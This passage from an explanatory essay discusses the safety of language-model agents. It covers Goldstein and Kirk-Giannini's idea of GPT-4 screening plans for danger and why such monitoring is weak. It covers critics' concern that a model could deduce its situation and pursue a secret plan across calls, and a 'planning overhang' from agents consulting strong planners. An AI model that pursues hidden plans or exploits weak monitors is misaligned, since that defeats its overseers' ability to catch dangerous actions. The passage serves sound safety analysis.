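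One of those assumptions is that somebody will notice a dangerous plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, but GPT-4 was unreliable even at checking block-stacking plans. Newer models are better at checking plans, but judging the danger of an open-ended plan is much harder than checking a block-stacking one. Readable plans are also less useful if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

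The philosophers also assume that the underlying model doesn't know it is part of an agent and forgets everything between calls, so it can't pursue a secret plan. Critics replied that a capable model could easily guess its situation from the prompt and work out the same secret plan again on each call. They also expected developers to train agents with reinforcement learning, which would push the agents' plans away from familiar human plans. Developers have since trained reasoning models this way, so the critics' concern applies more strongly now than it did to GPT-4.

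Planners that have no goals could also be dangerous. Suppose models become excellent planners before anyone builds effective goal-seeking agents. The first such agents could then consult an excellent planner and skip the clumsy stage that might have given people time to learn from the agents' mistakes. This "planning overhang" resembles the older idea of a hardware overhang, in which spare computing power lets a new AI system become powerful as soon as it exists. An agent that would reach its goal once in 1,000 attempts alone, but once in four with a planner's help, gains about 8 bits of optimization from the planner.

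The worry shows why a planner's lack of goals isn't enough to make its plans safe. But it applies when planners and agents are separate systems, and developers have mostly built agents from the same models that do well on planning tests. Those agents have improved along with the planners, and people have been able to see some of their failures. The overhang is larger for agents built from weaker models, since they can send questions to stronger ones, and their own planning scores therefore matter much less than the score of the best planner they can consult.
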